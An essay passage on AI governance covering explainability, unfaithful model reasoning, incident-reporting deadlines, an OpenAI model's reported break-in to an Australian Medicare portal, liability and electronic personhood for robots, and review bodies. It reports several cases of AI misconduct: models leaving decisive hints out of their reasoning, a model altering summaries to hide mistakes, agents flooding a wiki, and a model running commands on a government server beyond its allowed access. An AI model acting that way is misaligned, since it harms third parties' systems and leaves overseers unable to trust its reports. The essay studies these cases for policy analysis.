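Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" because he expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so nobody would know to ask for an explanation or an investigation. He also pointed to Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in trade-secret software. He answered the objection that openness would help malicious developers by arguing that they mainly lacked data, not algorithms. That reply is weaker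 for models trained largely on public text, because others can collect much of the same data.

### IEEE's five audiences and P7001

IEEE's *General Principles*, a chapter of its 2016 draft, came closest to separating these duties. The committee listed five groups that need transparency for different reasons: users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the wider public. It suggested a "why-did-you-do-that button" for people with a robot at home. Certifiers would see the algorithms and how the maker had verified them, and investigators would have securely stored sensor and internal data, like the data in an aircraft's flight recorder. Under its principle on responsibility, the committee also wanted makers or users to register details of each system, including its intended use, training data and optimisation goal. Someone could use such an entry to answer the question about the bank's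 model.

The committee asked for standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. IEEE gave the work to project P7001, under Alan Winfield, which produced IEEE 7001-2021. The standard grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for each group, so a robot can score well for accident investigators and badly for its owner. One of the levels for users requires the system to explain its most recent action on request, much like the 2016 button. The standard is voluntary, and a buyer, a regulator or someone else has to decide which level is good enough.

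A tester can easily check whether pressing the button produces an explanation. It is much harder to check whether the explanation is true.

### Why a trained network is hard to explain

An old-fashioned scorecard does not have this problem. Say the bank requires 50 points, and the applicant gets 40 for her income and 30 for steady work but loses 25 for missed payments. Her total is 45. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have passed without the missed payments, and that every applicant with missed payments loses 25 points.

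A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which combines weighted signals and sends the result onwards, so the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants 60 points, or 40 if they have both missed a payment and recently changed jobs. An applicant who has done both fails, and either fact could be called the reason. If the bank starts from a clean record and adds the missed payment first, the score stays at 60, then drops to 40 when the job change is added. In the opposite order, the score drops when the missed payment is added.

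One common method, the Shapley value, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, and assigns 10 points to each. This is a reasonable way to divide the effect, but the model never subtracts 10 points for anything. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 2^20 combinations, just over a million, so software often estimates the answer from a sample. An engineer also can't look up the rule about job changes, because nobody wrote one. Training adjusted a large set of numbers until the scores fitted the bank's past loans.

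The European Parliament's demand for computations in a comprehensible form is difficult to meet in full. A complete account of a large network is too long for anyone to follow, and a short one leaves out interactions that may have decided the case. A bank that uses such a network to decide on loans could switch to a simpler model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. It could also rerun the network with altered inputs and tell a rejected applicant which change would have got her the loan. That answer is accurate and useful to her, but several changes may work, and the bank can choose to mention the one least embarrassing to itself.

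### Reasons that a model writes itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can be an incomplete explanation of the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

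The experiment used models from early 2025 and exam questions with planted hints, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or to lending. It does show that a model can leave a decisive influence out of its reasoning. If an applicant's surname swayed the bank's model, the written reasons might include only her income.

OpenAI has since reported cases of active concealment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries of its work during training in ways that hid mistakes from users. OpenAI warned that these were individual instances and did not indicate how common such behaviour is. The company also acknowledged in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

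The European Parliament's proposed black box would store a machine's actions together with its logic, as though both were equally good evidence. For a language model, a log of the commands it ran and the files it opened gives investigators more reliable evidence than the reasons it wrote down.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a borrower refused a loan on that basis would probably qualify. The borrower would ask the bank rather than the model's developer, and the bank would have to describe the system's role in the procedure and the main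 elements of the decision.

This is less than the European Parliament asked for in 2017, because a bank can describe the main elements of a decision without explaining the network's computations. The right will also have no practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

Data protection law already gives her something similar. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an automated credit check had prevented a customer from getting a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the rerunning method described above and works even when nobody can interpret the network.

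### Published safety frameworks

The frameworks that large developers must now publish are the closest counterpart to Hibbard's demand. California also prohibits developers from lying about catastrophic risk or about whether they comply with their frameworks, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under California law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and divides most of these risks into tiers. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

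The framework shows which dangers OpenAI looks for and roughly what would count as serious. Hibbard wanted the purpose and means of every advanced system disclosed, and the framework gives neither. It also wouldn't help the refused borrower, even if her bank's model were built on one of OpenAI's, because it covers only risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

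New York's law lets developers redact information, for example to protect trade secrets or national security. Under the version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must describe and justify each redaction where possible, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator may therefore be able to read the redacted information.

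### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The early provisions on investigation require that someone be able to find the cause of a harm, but they don't require the company to report the harm. The later rules do, and they set deadlines.

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident: tampering with a model that leads to serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that leads to harm, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) specifies that the loss of control must lead to death or bodily injury. The developer's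 report gives the date of the incident and describes it. The state may share the report with other officials, but it is exempt from the Public Records Act.

From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

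The EU has two sets of deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days after they become aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadlines for general-purpose models are in a code of practice that OpenAI has signed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, they are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

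Some failures fit none of these categories. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and the company knew for weeks before Reuters reported it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI explained its silence by saying the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Nobody was hurt and no valuable data was lost, so probably none of the rules required a report. Yet an agent taking over somebody else's website is the sort of early warning a regulator would want.

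### The Medicare portal

A more serious case began on 18 June 2026, when OpenAI was testing an internal model on questions about public spending on medicine in Australia. The model failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, which runs the portal. The model had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

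OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, which fits Information Age's finding that OpenAI had logged the case by 12 August, Australian time. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in California. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the gap is 83 days, with 54 before OpenAI discovered the intrusion and 29 after.

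The table counts each deadline from 11 August, as if every rule had been in force and had covered OpenAI's internal model.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due by | Recipient | Would the case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 26 August | National authorities | No, because this was not a listed high-risk use |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 16 August | AI Office and national authorities | Arguably |
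| EU code of practice, serious harm | 15 days | 26 August | AI Office and national authorities | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 26 August | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 14 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |

OpenAI sent its email after every date in the table, but the company may not have missed a legal duty. Nobody was injured, and reading aggregate statistics is far from a catastrophe. California's category for evading safeguards covers deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the barriers in this case belonged to the portal. New York's definition closely follows California's. The EU code is the most likely to cover the case, depending on whether the breach was "serious". Services Australia first rated the impact as low, while the prime minister,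 Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" in remarks reported by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Even if the case had qualified under every rule in the table, all five reports would have gone to authorities in Europe or the United States, not Australia. None of these rules requires the developer to notify the owner of the system its model broke into. Services Australia needed to close the security hole, and a prompt report to officials in Sacramento would have helped only if one of them had passed it on.

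The wording of the reporting trigger also matters. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts". Under California's rule, a company might argue that it discovers an incident only once it has validated the facts. New York's reasonable-belief test leaves less room for that argument. Neither test would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Flight recorders are useful partly because a crash is obvious, so investigators know when to check them. OpenAI had kept the records that the early documents called for, but nobody had examined the relevant ones.

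Six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on other incidents. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. For a case opened on 11 August, the 12-day target would have been 27 August. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and Tom's Hardware reported that cases affecting a third party go on this track. Announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites attacks, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay a private warning to the owner.

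OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tips from the public. This was consistent with its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which it generally follows the recipient's procedure for reporting software flaws. That procedure suits a researcher who has noticed a flaw, but in this case OpenAI's model had already used the flaw. Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

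## Liability and the legal status of machines

Most of the early proposals held people responsible for what machines do but did not specify who should pay for damage. Asilomar's principle 9 describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, which wouldn't help a judge decide who owes how much. IEEE's committee on general principles asked legislatures and courts to clarify liability and left the rule to them. Scherer proposed tying a maker's liability to whether an agency had certified its system. The European Parliament's scheme was the most detailed, and it raised the possibility that a machine might one day be liable for damage itself.

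### Harm without fault

The European Parliament argued in its resolution that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in somebody's hands (recital AB). Existing rules work when a court can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it (AD). But a robot that learns from its own experience may do something nobody foresaw, and the Parliament concluded that courts could not then use the traditional rules to identify who should pay (AF).

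Suppose a delivery robot learns from its trips that cutting across gardens saves time. It breaks a gas pipe on one of these shortcuts, and the fire does €200,000 of damage to a family's house. The maker had tested the robot carefully and the delivery company that owns it had followed the instructions, so neither was negligent. If the law requires fault, the family can recover only from its own insurance, if it has any.

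The gap in the law was narrower than the recitals suggest. Members accepted in recital AD that a maker, operator, owner or user could be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. European product liability law has not required proof of negligence since 1985. Members wrote in recital AH that this law could cover only a robot's manufacturing defects, but under the 1985 directive a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect. The family could argue that a robot that drives into gas pipes fails that test.

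The claimants would still have to prove the defect, although the maker has the software and the data. The 1985 directive also excuses a maker if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, and this robot learned its short cut afterwards.

### What each remedy would pay

The resolution asks the European Commission to choose between two bases for liability (paragraph 53). Under strict liability, the family would have to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's harmful functioning (paragraph 54). Under a risk-management approach, liability falls on whoever could minimise the risk and deal with its effects (paragraph 55). That might be the delivery company, which chose the neighbourhood, or the maker, which could have stopped the robot from leaving the pavement. The family might have to wait while the two companies argued over which was liable.

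The first draft, Delvaux's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), had been firmer, proposing strict liability as the general rule.

The table applies each remedy to the fire, assuming that strict liability falls on the maker, that any liability limit is €50,000, and that an electronic person would hold the same amount.

| Remedy | Paragraphs | Who pays | What the family recovers |
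|---|---|---|---|
| None (liability only for fault) | – | Nobody | €0 |
| Strict liability | 53, 54 | The maker | €200,000 |
| Risk management | 53, 55 | Whoever could best have reduced the risk | €200,000, once a court has decided who that is |
| Compulsory insurance | 57, 59(a) | The insurer, out of premiums from makers or owners | €200,000, if the policy covers harm without fault |
| Compensation fund | 58, 59(b), 59(d) | The fund's contributors | €200,000, if the robot has no insurance and the fund is large enough |
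| Limited liability | 59(c) | Those who paid into a fund or took out joint insurance | €50,000 |
| Electronic personality | 59(f) | The robot | €50,000 |

Compulsory insurance would not be enough unless it accompanied strict liability or covered accidents regardless of fault. An ordinary liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes, and if the law requires fault, neither company owes the family anything. Members noted in paragraph 57 that car insurance covers human acts and failures, while a scheme for robots should take into account everyone in the chain of responsibility. A single policy covering the maker, the programmer and the owner would let the family claim without working out which of them was to blame.

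Such a policy need not cost much. If one robot in 1,000 causes a fire like this each year, the expected damage is €200 per robot, and the premium would be that plus the insurer's costs and profit.

A compensation fund would pay for damage that no insurance policy covers. Members asked the Commission to consider whether contributors should pay once, when the robot goes on the market, or periodically. Neither option makes careless companies pay more. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* suggests that insurance may encourage work on safety better than compensation does, which is plausible because an insurer can charge less for a robot with a good record.

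The clause on the fund also shows signs of hurried editing. Under paragraph 59(b), the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation for uninsured damage, but no second purpose follows. In Delvaux's draft, the fund would also have handled money in the robot's interests, including investments, donations and payments for its services. Members apparently deleted this second purpose without removing the words "not only".

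Limited liability would encourage companies to contribute, but at the victim's expense. Under the assumed limit, the family would lose €150,000. An injured person would have more protection because, except for property damage, paragraph 52 rules out restricting compensation merely because a machine caused the harm. If the robot had injured a pedestrian and the damages came to €200,000, the limit would not apply.

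The Legal Affairs Committee's report to the full European Parliament contained one more option, a way for consumers to claim compensation together, which the final resolution omits. The family would not have needed it. But if 10,000 customers each lost €20 to a faulty robot, their losses would also total €200,000, and few of them would sue alone.

### Dividing the bill

Paragraph 56 covers how several people share responsibility, and members reversed an important part of it. In Delvaux's draft, the greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. If a court decided that three-quarters of the robot's behaviour came from its own learning, then on the most natural reading people would owe €50,000 for the fire, and nobody would owe the other €150,000 unless the robot did. The draft thus created a gap in liability that electronic personality could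 fill.

In the adopted version, greater autonomy or learning ability increases the trainer's responsibility. That is better for the family and gives trainers a reason to be careful. But under the same paragraph, courts should not confuse skills that come from training with skills the robot taught itself, and the paragraph does not specify who is responsible for the second kind. Since this robot discovered the short cut by itself, the maker could use that distinction in its defence. The paragraph ends by placing responsibility, "at least at the present stage", on a human and not a robot.

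### The case for electronic personality

Paragraph 59(f) asks the Commission to consider creating a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. This was one of six options, and it is missing from the annex, which lists what the proposed law should contain. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* observed that the idea still caught everyone's attention, though it appeared halfway through the draft.

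Supporters, including some manufacturers, compared robots with companies, which are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but cannot marry. According to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *Europe Divided Over Robot 'Personhood'* (2018), supporters argued that the new status would merely put robots on a par with corporations and allow each robot to have its own insurance.

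In *A European perspective on robot law*, an interview with Weng (2016), Delvaux asked whether an owner should still be liable for damage caused by a smart robot that makes its own decisions. She thought electronic personality could be a way forward, but only as a second step, after lawmakers had dealt with drones and self-driving cars.

The likely advantage for a victim is having a single, obvious defendant. The family could use the robot's registration number to find its fund and make a claim, without knowing which company wrote the navigation software or who last updated it. However, paragraph 59(e) proposes the number and the link to a fund separately from legal personhood, so the family could have both without the robot becoming a legal person.

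### The experts' letter

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject the proposed legal status for robots. The letter called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, and the number had reached 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

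The signatories made a technical argument and a legal one. They first denied that self-learning robots make it impossible to prove who is liable, and attributed that belief to science fiction and exaggerated ideas of what robots could do. Speakers at a seminar in Utrecht that May agreed that people could still trace the human involvement in a robot's decisions. This was probably right for the robots of 2018 but is less certain for later systems. Unpredictable behaviour is not a new problem for the law, however. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, pointed out to Gizmodo that people don't hold cats legally responsible, though cats also make autonomous decisions.

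The signatories' legal argument was that no existing model of legal status fits robots. If a robot's status were modelled on that of a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, including rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with the rights of people. A company has people who represent and direct it, and the signatories asserted that a robot does not. They also rejected the trust, in which one person manages assets for the benefit of another.

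The argument about human rights is the weakest part of the letter. A legislature can give a robot a duty to pay without giving it a right to dignity, just as it lets companies own land but not vote. Members of the European Parliament had already removed the phrase "specific rights and obligations" from Delvaux's draft. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she replied to the letter on 13 April 2018 that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences.

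The sociologist James Hughes agreed that existing robots should have no rights, but he told Gizmodo that the letter was wrong to exclude the possibility for future ones. Whether a robot should have rights depends on what it is like, for example whether it can suffer, and has little bearing on who should pay for damage it causes.

### Robots as liability shields

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a more careful case in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since legal personality is a useful fiction that lawmakers have already extended to companies and rivers. They also held that different legal persons can have different rights and duties. But they objected that a right or duty on paper may be impossible to enforce.

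They illustrated the danger with the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. It was a legal person separate from its members, and the English courts found no rule that would make the member states pay, so the creditors had no legal recourse. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do.

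Bryson and her co-authors expected people to use electronic persons in the same way, giving robots the legally risky work and keeping the profits. They also considered a robot that nobody directed, in which case a court that pierced the veil would find no one behind it. The robot might start with money in an account, but that money could easily be moved out, and a court cannot usefully jail a robot or obtain an apology from it. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the open letter, told Raconteur that the status could let companies "slime out of their responsibilities" to consumers and victims.

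### Whether the company analogy holds

The analogy is sound as legal technique, but it doesn't help the family much. A company with €50,000 and no insurance would also leave them €150,000 short. Limited liability is tolerable for companies partly because shareholders can lose their investment and directors can be taken to court for their own wrongdoing. A legal status for robots could limit liability without these safeguards.

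If people make and operate the robot, as they do with any delivery robot now on the road, making the robot liable instead of them weakens their reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that a sensor costing €80 per robot each year would prevent the fires described earlier, which occur once a year for every 1,000 robots. Without the sensor, a maker liable for the full damage expects to lose €200 per robot each year, so it buys the sensor. A maker that can lose only the €50,000 it put into each electronic person expects to lose €50 per robot, so it saves money by leaving the sensor out, and families like this one bear the other €150 of expected damage.

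The case for a separate fund for the robot is strongest when there is nobody else to sue, for example because its maker and owner have both closed down. But a fund holding €50,000 still can't cover €200,000 of damage. Paragraph 52 wouldn't solve this problem even for an injured pedestrian, because setting no limit on a claim doesn't add money to the fund.

Gizmodo mentions the possibility of a robot paying for its own insurance from its earnings. That might work for premiums of a few hundred euros a year, but it would be a poor way to pay for a large accident afterwards. A robot that earned €30,000 a year after costs would need five years to pay the missing €150,000, and somebody would have to keep it running in the meantime.

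Insurance of €200,000 would compensate the family in full whether the robot was an electronic person or property, so the analogy with companies fails as an argument about compensation. Electronic personality might still be useful for contracts, which members raised in recital AG, if machines begin to negotiate and trade for themselves. Even then, a machine's business partners can ask for a guarantee before they sign, which the family had no chance to do because it never chose to deal with the robot.

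### Parliament's second attempt

In March 2018, the European Commission (2018) invited applications to join a group of experts on liability and new technologies. The group reported in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could and should be held responsible for any harm the systems caused.

The European Parliament then abandoned the idea of giving machines legal personality. In October 2020 it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI, steered by Axel Voss, who four years earlier had proposed cutting the warning about human survival from Delvaux's draft. The resolution includes a draft regulation based on the position that AI systems "have neither legal personality nor human conscience". Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable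 for fault, which the law would presume unless they disproved it.

If the regulation had listed delivery robots as high-risk, the delivery company would have owed the family the full €200,000, which is below the proposed €1 million ceiling for property damage. The proposed €2 million ceiling for death and injury is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution, since a victim with €3 million in medical costs would recover less because an AI system had caused the injury.

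Voss's version kept strict liability and compulsory insurance, the two remedies in the table that pay the family in full without a dispute over who controlled the risk. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of the regulation, and only one became law.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold in October 2026 remains under the 1985 rules.

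The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server, but exempts free open-source software developed outside a business. This corrects a weakness that Robohub had pointed out in the Parliament's scheme, which mostly concerned robots even though software makes them autonomous. For example, the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would not have met the Parliament's definition of a smart robot because it had no body.

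The directive also deals with both of the family's problems under the 1985 rules. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. In judging safety, the court considers the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after its sale. If a defect came from software still under the maker's control, the maker can no longer escape liability just because the defect appeared later.

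The family would therefore have a good chance of recovering all €200,000, even though the maker was not negligent. The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that member states may restrict. The directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, so if the robot had burned down a shop, the shopkeeper would have to rely on national law.

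The EU did not adopt the proposed requirements for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. If the maker is bankrupt, the victim's family may get nothing. The directive allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes in such cases but does not require this. When the maker is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue someone inside it, such as the importer, under the directive.

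### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, concerned claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that somebody had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

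The withdrawal makes no difference in the case of the fire, because neither company was at fault. It matters more to the woman who was refused a loan by a bank's model. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not her purely financial loss. If the bank used the model carelessly, she has to rely on national law to recover money and, in some cases, on anti-discrimination or data protection rules. Unless national law presumes that the bank's carelessness led to the refusal, she may have to prove how it did, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain the model.

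### American laws against AI personhood

American legislators have addressed the status of machines more directly. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to deny AI personhood by law, providing that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in a similar list. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood.

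Liability does not seem to have been the main reason for these laws. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives. It finds that legislators used genetics as their test for personhood, which they had carried over from laws that treat embryos as persons. A genetic test excludes every machine, however capable it becomes. Delvaux's proposal depended instead on what a machine could do. It covered at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as well as cases in which a robot makes its own decisions or deals with other people independently.

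Idaho's and Utah's laws prevent a company from naming its robot as the person who owes damages. This blocks at least the simplest form of the liability shield that Bryson and her co-authors feared, but it doesn't settle who is liable. If a delivery robot burned down a family's house in Idaho, the family would still have to establish under ordinary state law that the robot's maker or the delivery company was liable.

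## Who would check: review boards, agencies and auditors

A court can make a robot's maker pay for a fire only after it has happened. Five of the early documents also proposed bodies that would examine machines, or advise on them, before anything went wrong. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* made the most cautious proposal, a standing commission to advise the government. The table compares the proposed bodies by who would appoint them, what they could see and what they could stop.

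| Proposed by | Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Review board inside each organisation | The organisation | The project, from its start | Not specified |
| IEEE | International review body | Not specified | Products, at release and afterwards | Not specified |
| Altman | New US agency | Not specified | What systems can do, but not how they work | By implication, work that lacks the required safeguards |
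| European Parliament | EU agency for robotics and AI | Not specified | Not specified, though it would monitor robots in use | Nothing |
| European Parliament | Research ethics committees | Research organisations | Mainly research with human participants | Research that it judges unethical |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Standing commission | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing |
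| Scherer | Certifying agency | The executive, with the legislature's approval | Source code and test results | Nothing, but it can refuse a certificate |

### Review boards inside companies

IEEE's committee on AGI and superintelligence modelled its proposed review boards on those that examine research plans in medicine and social science. Board members, who would be impartial experts from several fields, would work with researchers from the beginning of a project, and events chosen in advance would trigger a special review. The committee hoped that boards would follow common standards, perhaps from the Partnership on AI. It also thought that boards would protect the organisations doing the research from lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

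Medical boards have legal authority. In the United States, federal rules require a board's approval for most government-funded research on human subjects, and the board can suspend a study. The boards IEEE proposed would "support and oversee" researchers, but the committee did not specify what would happen if a company went ahead despite a board's objection.

The committee gave DeepMind and Lucid AI as examples of organisations that already had boards, but neither example shows that a board can restrain the company that appoints it. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 but never published the members' names. Journalists were still asking for them in January 2017, a month after IEEE's draft appeared. Google DeepMind later reviewed its work through councils led by its own senior staff, not the impartial experts that IEEE wanted. Lucid AI, which sold software based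 on a large database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, had an ethics panel by 2015. The company and its panel seem to have wound down within a few years.

A company can also abolish its board. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one member.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more explicit authority. In 2024 the company gave it the power to delay the release of a model. Its members sit on OpenAI's board of directors, so they can probably see more than an outside panel could, but they also help run the company whose product they would be delaying.

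Another IEEE committee, on research methods, recommended an independent, internationally coordinated body to check products at release and as they changed afterwards. Its members pointed out that cars could download new parking software without an independent review, and that nobody could issue a seal of approval for Jibo, a companion robot whose makers promised that it would watch children. They also wanted a certification scheme, and cited Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* as a good start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

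IEEE did not explain how the internal boards and the international body would divide the work. Having both is arguably useful, since an internal board would learn of a dangerous project earlier and the company would find an outside body harder to ignore.

### Agencies and commissions that would mostly advise

Altman wanted a new US agency because, he wrote, the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous two years or so. He probably meant the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Companies could keep their methods secret, so an inspector who saw only a demonstration might not be able to tell whether a system lacked an ability or was hiding it. The outside code reviews that Altman suggested might help.

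The European Parliament's proposed agency would have had its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. It would have monitored robots across industries, identified good practice and recommended new rules. Members also wanted annual reports on developments in robotics. The agency would have advised national and European authorities, which would have made the decisions. Members noted in paragraph 67 that setting up an agency would have financial implications, which may be why they only asked the Commission to consider one.

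The same agency might have run the register of advanced robots, though registration would not have shown that a robot was safe. The European Parliament wanted investigators to have access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details after an accident. For vital medical devices such as robotic limbs, it suggested that makers deposit their designs and source code with an independent body, much as publishers deposit books in a national library, so that someone else could repair a patient's device if the maker stopped supporting it.

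The EU AI Act has a rough equivalent of the robot register that members of the European Parliament wanted. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to enter most of the listed types in an EU database before selling them. The database also covers software without a body, but it records each type of system, whereas the members wanted each robot to have its own registration number linking it to its compensation fund.

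The European Parliament also annexed model licences for designers and users to its resolution. No authority would issue or revoke them, as one does with driving licences, so they are really codes of conduct. The designers' licence has 13 instructions, including the one on kill switches. Under the users' licence, people may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent, and they may expect a robot to perform any task it was explicitly designed for. A person who broke these rules could keep using the robot unless another law prevented it.

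One instruction to designers does involve another person's judgement, because they should obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment or involve people in developing it. If the committee later finds that a study is unethical, it should consider withdrawing its approval, and the work should stop, at least temporarily. This is the most explicit power to stop research in any of the early documents, although the charter that contains it has no legal force of its own. The power also has a large gap, because these committees normally review research with human participants, and a company can train a language model without any.

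The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee proposed to base its commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. Members would include lawyers, philosophers, engineers and people from industry, campaigning organisations and the public. They would draw up principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The last phrase is surprisingly strong, since it allows that AI development itself might need limits.

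Several witnesses had suggested models for such a body. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the early 1980s, which led to a law and a licensing authority. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK thought AI would probably need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation charity Nesta, had complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The proposed commission would have taken on that task, but its advice would have had effect only if ministers acted on it.

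### How Scherer's certificate works

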